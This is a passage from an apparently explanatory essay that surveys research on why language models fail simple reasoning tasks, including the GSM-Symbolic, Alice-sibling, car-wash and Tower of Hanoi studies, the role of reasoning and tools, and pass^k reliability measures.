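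But not every model failure resembles a human one. Song and colleagues distinguish errors that reproduce human biases from errors that occur because models lack a skill people have. The reversal curse looks much more like a missing skill. Even when models and people make similar errors, the causes can differ. Song and colleagues trace the models' biases partly to human writing in the training data, partly to later training that rewards answers people prefer, and partly to the transformer's design.

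People may also find it harder to catch a bias they share with models than an error that only machines make. Someone checking a model's argument will probably notice a wrong sum, but may accept an invalid step because its conclusion is true, just as the model did.

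## Familiar puzzles with a detail changed

In 2023, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are about equally hard, but the first is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears all over the internet, and the second has no particular use.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that such errors come from next-token training. They predicted that a model would do better when the task is common in internet text, when the right answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is. They predicted this even for tasks with only one right answer, such as calculations, where these factors ought to make no difference.

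"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a message by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. The size of the shift also affected the results. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

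Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows how a common answer can win. Let $A$ be the common answer, $B$ the right one and $q$ the question. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid q)}{P(B \mid q)} = \frac{P(q \mid A)}{P(q \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The last fraction is the *prior*, which compares how probable the two answers are before considering the question. If $A$ is 1,000 times as common as $B$, the question has to favour $B$ by more than 1,000 to 1 for $B$ to be the more probable answer. In a cipher, the letters rule out every answer but one, so the prior shouldn't matter. But a network that processes the letters imperfectly doesn't completely rule out the wrong answers, so a strong prior can decide the outcome.

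McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, so their results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. They also left out the effects of later training.

### Three explanations for the same wrong answer

If a model solves a well-known puzzle but fails when a detail changes, one possible reason is a strong prior toward the answer that usually goes with such wording. In that case, most of its errors should be that answer, and removing the words that make the question look familiar should reduce the errors. Both predictions should hold even for unpublished questions.

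Another possible reason is *contamination*, meaning that the test questions and answers were in the model's training text. The model may then have memorized the original puzzle without being able to solve others of that kind. If so, models should score higher on the published questions than on new ones that are equally hard, and they should start to pass a test after its publication.

The changed question may also be ambiguous, and the model may have answered a reasonable reading that the researchers didn't intend. If so, people should also disagree about the answer, and the model should answer correctly once the question is clarified. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same question.

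### School problems with an irrelevant detail

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 test questions in GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 school word problems. They generated 50 versions of each question, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. They gave 25 models eight solved examples before each question and let the models write out their steps.

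Another set of questions adds a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
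|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Most models did slightly worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as one possible explanation. They also conclude, much more broadly, that current models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

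The small drops are weak support for that conclusion. A model that gets 87% of such questions right in the long run will usually score between 80% and 94% on any given 100. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that a proper test has to allow for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their differences are not statistically significant if both scores are treated as uncertain. They reply that a true reasoner who solves a problem should also solve it when the names change, so there should be almost no random variation to allow for. But this is an argument about consistency, and a model can be inconsistent without having memorized the original questions.

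Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and accounted for differences in question difficulty. They found a significant change in accuracy for only eight, and for five of those it disappeared under all four of the other prompt formats they tried. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so ordinary arithmetic errors could explain some of the remaining drops.

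Neither objection explains the much larger drops when an irrelevant detail is added. Contamination can't easily explain them either, at least for GPT-4o, which did as well with new names and numbers as on the original questions. A strong prior could explain them, because nearly every number in a school word problem matters, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar sentences that did call for a subtraction. But a person who knows this convention might also assume that the writer mentioned a number for a reason, so it is hard to tell here whether the errors come from a strong prior or from an ambiguous question.

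*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tried to remove the ambiguity in March 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant details, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945. Accuracy on these dropped by almost the same amount as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the added details were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. It rejected, for example, the detail that three of a basketball player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change his total. On the 117 questions, accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. This was true of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and even an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so better models can't fully explain the smaller drop.

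That result is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but the filter may also have removed some real failures, because a detail that one language model readily recognizes as irrelevant is probably easy for other models to ignore. A second check, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop disappeared there too. Some of the original errors are also hard to defend as reasonable readings of the question. One question lists the current prices of school supplies that Liam buys and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90. The published results don't include human scores on these questions, which would help show how misleading the details are.

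### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Changing only the names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o in that test, but changing the numbers had a huge effect in a much simpler problem. Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) introduced this problem, and Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) give fuller results in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*.

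The researchers used four versions of the puzzle that differed only in the numbers of brothers and sisters and the order in which they were mentioned, and ran each version at least 30 times per model and prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had one brother and four sisters. Even when the models could write out their reasoning, the best averages across the four versions were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Most of the other models stayed below 40%, and many never solved the puzzle. The models often defended their wrong answers with confident explanations.

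Nezhurina and colleagues also asked how many girls there are in the family. This question requires the same addition and has the same answer as the original, but models that had almost always failed the original did well on it. So they could count Alice as a girl and add one. The error seems to arise when they have to work out the relationships from her brother's position.

The question assumes that all the children have the same parents, but that ambiguity should affect all four versions about equally, because their wording is nearly identical. A habit of repeating the number of sisters given in the question should also affect them about equally. Such a habit might explain why models get the problem wrong, but the change in GPT-4's accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100% when the numbers were different remains unexplained.

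Later models show some evidence of contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved nearly all the original versions, and still did when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a version with both, in which Alice has three sisters, her brother Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to nearly 100% on most of the original versions but stayed poor on the one with Alice and Bob. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but the problem had been public only since May 2024, which left little time for it to get into Claude's training data.

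Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on newer versions of the problem to limit the effect of contamination. One version gives Alice male and female friends instead of siblings, and specifies that they are all friends with each other and have no other friends. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on this version, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, which also did poorly at counting list items, scored 0.3% on the friends version and 94% on MATH-500. Most of the reasoning models did far better than ordinary models, but their accuracy still varied widely with the numbers used in the problem.

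OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were more dependable, averaging over 70% across this problem and two harder ones. But even o1-preview scored below 60% on one version of a problem about colleagues and above 80% on another. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from these results how the leading models of late 2026 would do. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults, and arguably even children, can easily solve the original problem.

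### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a new question was circulating online. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to language models, put the question to 53 models. The models had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give a reason. According to Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 of them said "walk" on the first attempt. He then asked each model ten more times:

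| Correct answers out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and DeepSeek v3.2 (1) |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and all the Claude models except Opus 4.6 |

Only five of the 11 models that passed the first time were right in all ten repetitions. One of the others, Perplexity's Sonar, first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the repetitions, it gave the same argument but always chose "walk". A single correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model can solve even this one question.

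Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, which may not give every model the same amount of reasoning before it answers. In the raw data for Opper's *1x run results*, each answer comes before its reason. If the models wrote them in that order, the reasons couldn't have affected the answers. This might help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "walk" and added that this would let the user "easily transport your car to the wash".

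Wunderlich also had another company ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". A wrong answer is therefore an elementary failure by the definition used here, but more than a quarter of the people made the same mistake. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may have understood the question differently.

Ambiguity probably isn't the main reason for the models' errors. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the puzzle 20 times under each of several conditions. The model was never right when it received only the question, and was right 30% of the time when the prompt also described the car and where it was parked. If the errors came only from ambiguity about the car's location, this information should have helped much more. When the model had to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering,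 it was right 85% of the time.

The same instruction worked for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). But when the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right 30% of the time with one prompt and never with another.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) provides the best evidence for a strong prior. It compares the probabilities that seven models gave to the two answers when they had to respond immediately, using the score

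$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

Six of the models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. If these scores are natural logarithms, "walk" was between about nine and a million times as probable as "drive". Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. As the distance grew, the preference for walking fell along much the same curve as it did in a question about going to a coffee shop. These models seem mostly to have answered the more common question, whether a place is close enough to walk to. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this *salience bias*, because the question states the distance but only implies the need to bring the car.

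The remaining model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings but had chosen it only once in Wunderlich's ten repetitions, so which models pass depends partly on how the question is asked.

Some later models answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in a poll by Opper, and GPT-5.4 did the same in Opper's *I have a car I need to wash*, which words the question slightly differently. Each model answered only once, so these results don't give an error rate. But in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 chose driving.

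Contamination now makes correct answers harder to interpret. In another Opper poll, Sonar Pro chose the car, but its explanation mentioned the "AI car wash test" and the typical mistake of focusing on the distance. A new question with a different errand but the same kind of unstated requirement would better test whether newer models have overcome the problem.

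## Written reasoning and tools: what they repair and where they fail

Setting out the situation first made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better at the car wash puzzle. The reason writing helps is easier to see in arithmetic, where every line is either right or wrong.

### One multiplication, line by line

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, uses 742 × 89 as an example. A model that writes out its work can first produce the *partial products*, one for each digit of 89, and then add them:

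$$\begin{aligned} 742 \times 9 &= 6678 \\ 742 \times 80 &= 59360 \\ 6678 + 59360 &= 66038 \end{aligned}$$

The model can also break each line into single-digit steps. For 742 × 9, it can write that 2 × 9 is 18, so the last digit is 8 and the carry is 1. Next, 4 × 9 plus 1 is 37, which gives a 7 and a carry of 3, and 7 × 9 plus 3 is 66. Each step multiplies two digits and adds a carry no larger than 8, so there are only 900 combinations, few enough for a network to learn them all. The digits and the carry are already in the text, so a single forward pass only has to find them and produce one small result. Longer numbers need more steps, but the steps are hardly any harder. A model can still pick the wrong digits from a long text, as the misalignment errors in addition show.

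Later passes rely on the text, so they also carry forward its mistakes. If the model is computing 742 × 89 and writes 742 × 9 = 6778, its last line becomes 6778 + 59360 = 66138. The addition is correct, but the product is wrong. Nothing in the text marks 6778 as unreliable, and attention draws on it exactly as it would have drawn on the correct value, 6678. The model can find the mistake only by doing more work, such as calculating 742 × 90 = 66780 and subtracting 742 to get 66038, which doesn't match.

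### Training models to check their work

Next-token training gives a model little practice at correcting its own mistakes, because books and websites mostly contain finished solutions, which rarely show an error being found and fixed. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a whole attempt more probable if its final answer is right, regardless of the steps that led to it.

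Suppose a model makes two attempts at 742 × 89, and both contain the incorrect line 742 × 9 = 6778. One continues to 66138 and gets no reward. The other checks its result against 742 × 90 − 742, starts again and gets the reward for 66038. Training then makes the check and the restart more likely too, even if nobody wrote examples of them for the model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2015 proposal to train language models by reinforcement learning so that they would learn to correct their own mistakes instead of adding to them.

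Rewarding a model for a correct final answer also reinforces any needless checks it made along the way. This may be why reasoning models often keep working after they have solved an easy problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often reached the right solution to a small puzzle early in its chain of thought and then explored wrong ones.

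It is unclear how much new ability this training adds. Shojaee's team compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on MATH-500, a collection of mathematics problems, using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Given the same total number of tokens, both kinds of model did about equally well, so on those problems the training seems mainly to have made right answers more frequent. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, and their lead was larger on the 2025 questions. The newer questions may require more reasoning, or the older ones may have leaked into the training text. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, which makes a leak more plausible. To avoid this ambiguity, the team turned to puzzles that a program can generate in any size.

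### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, with $n$ discs stacked on the first in order of size. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The other $n-1$ discs have to be moved out of the way before the largest can move, and then moved back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ discs take $2^n - 1$ moves. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

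Apple's researchers used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers must swap sides, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3, and a few other reasoning models, all from early 2025 or before. On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

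The reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached that size, although they mostly had plenty of room left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, made no real difference on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalizes.

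Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) He argued that long solutions came close to the output limit, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models succeeded when they could answer with a program instead of a list of moves.

The River Crossing objection is correct. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle with $N$ pairs and a boat that holds $k$ people has a solution only if $k \geq 4$ or $N \leq 2k - 1$, so with a three-person boat it is solvable for at most five pairs. Apple's revised paper leaves out the cases with six or more pairs. But most of the models had already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four moves.

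The objection about output limits is much weaker. A move takes about ten tokens, according to Lawsen, and the models could write up to 64,000:

| Discs | Moves needed | Tokens for the list | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly always right |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | First error typically around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | First error typically around move 100 |
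| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Claude's first error came before move 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | The list exceeds the limit, and the revised paper omits this size |

Lawsen first estimated that the models would reach their output limit at seven or eight discs, because he assumed they rewrote the full list of moves at every step. In a corrected version, he accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues instead that the models cut their answers short on purpose, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That could explain some of the shorter chains of thought, but not a wrong move at move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models write out complete Tower of Hanoi solutions, and reports that their output never broke off early.

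*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, was given the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven discs, which takes at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct. At move 23 it put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3, which is illegal. It kept making invalid moves until move 63, when it wrote that all the discs were on the last peg.

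Lawsen asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, whereas a full list of moves would have taken over 300,000. He ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee's team object that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model can reproduce one without working anything out. Both sides seem to be right. The models could supply the method, which makes it hard to say that they didn't know how to solve the puzzle, but supplying the method is a different task from carrying it out for 32,767 moves.

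When Shojaee and colleagues removed chance by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, its accuracy with eight discs fell to nearly zero, compared with 18.2% under random sampling, so unlucky draws over a long answer are not the main cause of the failures. The most probable token can also be wrong, so errors could still accumulate at a constant rate, but that doesn't fit the other results. If the first error with eight discs comes around move 40, the model gets about 2.5% of its moves wrong. At that rate it should fail the five-disc puzzle about half the time, but Claude almost never did. The chance of an error on each move must therefore rise as the puzzle or the answer gets longer.

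### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues separate *planning* (deciding on the steps) from *execution* (carrying them out). They read Apple's result as a failure of execution, because the models follow the right plan for many moves before they go wrong. This would also explain why putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

To study execution alone, they designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If each step is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, as in the formula for close carries, the chance of a perfect run falls to 50% after

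$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. With $p = 99\%$ this is 69 steps, and with $p = 99.9\%$ it is 693. A small gain on a short test can thus mean a much longer run without errors.

Real models did worse than the formula predicts. Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without intermediate steps, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined over the course of the task, possibly because the text grew longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes.

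Sinha's team separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's previous answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring the model's accuracy at turn 100. When the record contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy, while very large ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect. But all the ordinary models became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from the same training that lets a model pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a network has learned to continue the pattern of the text so far, a long series of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

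Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't show this effect, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that they worked out each turn from scratch, without referring to earlier answers or having their old chains of thought in the context. This second explanation has some support, because ordinary models improved when the researchers deleted their history. Telling those models to check their answers helped less.

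Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with Apple's finding that reasoning models facing a hard puzzle often fixate on an early wrong attempt. In Apple's study, the wrong attempts were in the chain of thought that the model was still writing, whereas Sinha's team put the errors in earlier turns. A reasoning model might well ignore an error in an earlier turn and still fixate on one in its current chain of thought.

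Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha's team measured how many words' values a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even very large models managed no more than six. With them, the limit rose to over 100 for DeepSeek-R1, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5, then the newest. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, so this task is easier to split up than the Tower of Hanoi, where every move depends on the one before.

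Mistakes in carrying out a long plan can't explain all of Apple's results. A model that goes wrong on the fourth move of River Crossing has had few chances to make such a mistake, so it probably never had a good plan. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web. If so, this is another case of models doing better on familiar problems.

Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, also found a weakness in search. They asked models to combine four numbers into 24 using the basic operations. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 6 can be combined as (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. No standard procedure leads to the answer, so one has to try combinations. Rahman and Mishra report that the models handled ordinary calculation well but consistently failed at this game. The claim of consistent failure is too strong for at least one model, OpenAI's o1. It averaged 90% over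 four equally large sets of problems, including the game, so it must have solved at least 60% of the games.

### A million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training.

The system asks the model for one move at a time. Each call contains the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes on to the next call. No call includes any earlier moves, so old mistakes can't influence new ones. When Meyerson and colleagues added discs, the error rate per move stayed about the same. That is strong evidence that a model, at least when it has the strategy, fails because it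 has to produce a long solution in one go, rather than because of the number of discs.

Even one error in a thousand would almost certainly ruin a run of a million moves. The system therefore asks for every move several times and accepts an answer only when it is $k$ votes ahead of any other. In the worst case all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and the votes are independent, the system then picks the right move with probability

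$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 99.9\%$, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 35% with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three. Meyerson's team used a lead of three, which required more than three million calls to the model, and every move the system accepted was right.

Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could execute, probably because the votes were on the result of a whole chain of steps. If a chain is long enough, nearly every attempt contains a mistake, and the right answer gets few votes or none. Voting on each move instead catches an error before later moves depend on it.

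The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Meyerson's team checked this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves. No move was wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves proved much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such shared errors, the system discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and circular.

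When a model's most probable answer is wrong, voting makes errors more likely. Voting would not have helped the models that chose "walk" in every repetition of the car wash test.

The other limit is that Meyerson and colleagues did the planning themselves. They supplied the strategy, which is the one models most often generate on their own, and decided what counted as a step. They regard it as an open question whether a system can find such a division for other kinds of work. They report promising results from an early version that splits up long multiplications by itself.

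### Stating a rule and following it

GPT-4.1-mini followed its written strategy well, one move at a time. Zhang argues that language models in general can't be relied on to do this, because they learn to describe a procedure and to carry it out as separate skills. When he asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, it chose 9.11 and gave the difference as 0.21. When he asked it to explain how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly, used the same two numbers as its example and found that 9.9 is larger.

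Part of the reason models say 9.11 is larger than 9.9 may be that 9.11 has other uses. In a test on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, Zhang had the model continue the phrase "9.11 is a". The likely continuations included "day" and "tragedy", while those for 9.9 included "number" and "decimal". In software, version 9.11 also comes after version 9.9.

Zhang's evidence for two separate skills is less convincing. He wrote each of 250 calculations as an instruction, as an equation and as a short story with the result. In Llama 2 7B's internal representations, the instructions formed one cluster, far from the equations and stories. But instructions differ from equations in vocabulary and length, so they would likely cluster separately whether or not the model can use them to calculate.

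He also claims that the limit is architectural, and that neither more training nor larger models will remove it. He supports this with a proof that the second step of a transformer layer can't multiply exactly when the numbers may be arbitrarily large. This is true of a single pass, but a model that writes partial products never has to multiply large numbers in one pass. It needs only the 900 small combinations. Claude's own explanation also suggests that writing out the steps helps, since it got the comparison right as soon as it wrote out the method. The example does show that a model may know a reliable procedure and answer without using it, which in an agent could be as harmful as not knowing the procedure.

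### What a code interpreter removes and leaves

If a model can run code, it can write `742 * 89` and have Python compute the product. A few lines of Python will also print every move of the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, without a million rounds of voting. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure reasoning, which is sensible if one wants to know what a network can do by itself. They add that a model that can't follow a sequence of steps can hardly write complex programs or coordinate several tools. Lawsen's test counts against this, but only for a program that the models had probably seen many times.

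A tool can't help if the model doesn't call it. Few people would use a calculator to compare 9.9 with 9.11, and a model may also skip the tool when a question looks easy. Zhang considers this the main weakness of tool use, because the model has to detect when its own answer is unreliable.

Code doesn't help when a model misunderstands the question. If the models that subtracted Oliver's five small kiwis had used Python, they could have written `44 + 58 + 2*44 - 5` and received 185, which is the correct result for that expression but the wrong answer to the question. Python reports an error if the code is malformed, but it can't check whether the code matches the question. The model can also miscopy numbers into the program or, as in Bie and colleagues' additions, miscopy the result.

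Besides calculating, tools can check a model's moves and take over part of its memory. A simulator like Apple's would have rejected Qwen3-4B's illegal move before the model could build on it. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) studies *state space models*, which keep a summary of fixed size instead of attending to the whole text. The researchers trained some of them to use a search command that lists every place where a pattern occurs. These models could then solve a logic problem on networks of 1,000 points, larger than those in their training. But they had learned this particular task, so the result doesn't show how well a general-purpose model would use such a command.

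Some steps don't fit into a program. Sinha and colleagues describe an agent that books flights. It can use a calculator for discounts and travel times, but it also has to read the airline's reviews, decide whether a cheaper ticket is worth a bad connection, and get through every flight on the list without losing track of what the traveller asked for.

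## How often current models fail easy questions

An agent that compares forty flights has to get the same kind of easy question right forty times in a row. Most published test scores don't show whether a model can do that, because they give the share of questions it got right with one attempt at each.

### Right once and right every time

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Researchers then use three measures:

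$$\text{pass@1} = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them are. A model's score on a whole test is the average over the questions. Here is how three imaginary models would do on a test of ten questions:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
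| Always gets nine right and one wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always gets eight right, has a 50% chance on two | 90% | 99% | 81% |

Both models get the same score on single attempts. The model that makes random mistakes scores close to perfect on pass@4 but poorly on pass^4. The model that can't do one of the questions gets the same score on all three measures, because repeated attempts don't change its results.

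Pass@k is useful to a mathematician who can throw away failed proofs and needs only one that works. A firm whose agent pays invoices needs every attempt to succeed, so pass^k suits it better. Guessing also raises pass@k. Tossing a coin to answer a yes-or-no question gives a pass@4 of 94%, so a high pass@k is good evidence of an ability only if the question has many possible answers.

### Sixteen right answers

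On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests how consistently models answer 544 easy questions. Kelly and colleagues collected posts from X and Reddit showing new models making elementary errors, then wrote fresh questions of the same kinds. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search and could not run code.

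The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to get 16 answers right, four attempts at each of the four questions. Faisal reports that the researchers collected six answers to every question. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six answers is to take all 15 ways of choosing four of them and calculate the share with no errors. If one of the six answers is wrong, only 5 of the 15 choices have no errors, so a single wrong answer lowers the question's score from 1 to one third.

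Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading companies' best and some cheaper, faster versions. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and solved every family at least once, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. On the latter measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a family score like Astra's has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

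Even the weakest model solved 98.5% or more of the families at least once. Most of these failures therefore look like insufficient reliability rather than missing abilities, although some of the successes may be lucky guesses.

The drop from 97% to 86% is much smaller than independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, a model that gets each answer right with probability 0.97 would get four in a row right with probability $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$ and 16 in a row with probability $0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$. For Astra, independent errors would give $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$, but it scored 92.4%.

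So the errors must be clustered. Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong. If all of these fell in the 7.6% of families that it didn't solve reliably, it got about 29% of the answers in those families wrong and none in the others. This resembles the third imaginary model, which is reliable on most questions and unreliable on a few. The formula $(1-p)^n$ fitted close carries quite well, but because errors cluster, using a model's average error rate for $p$ would give a badly wrong estimate of its chances on a series of mixed easy questions.

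### How the questions were chosen

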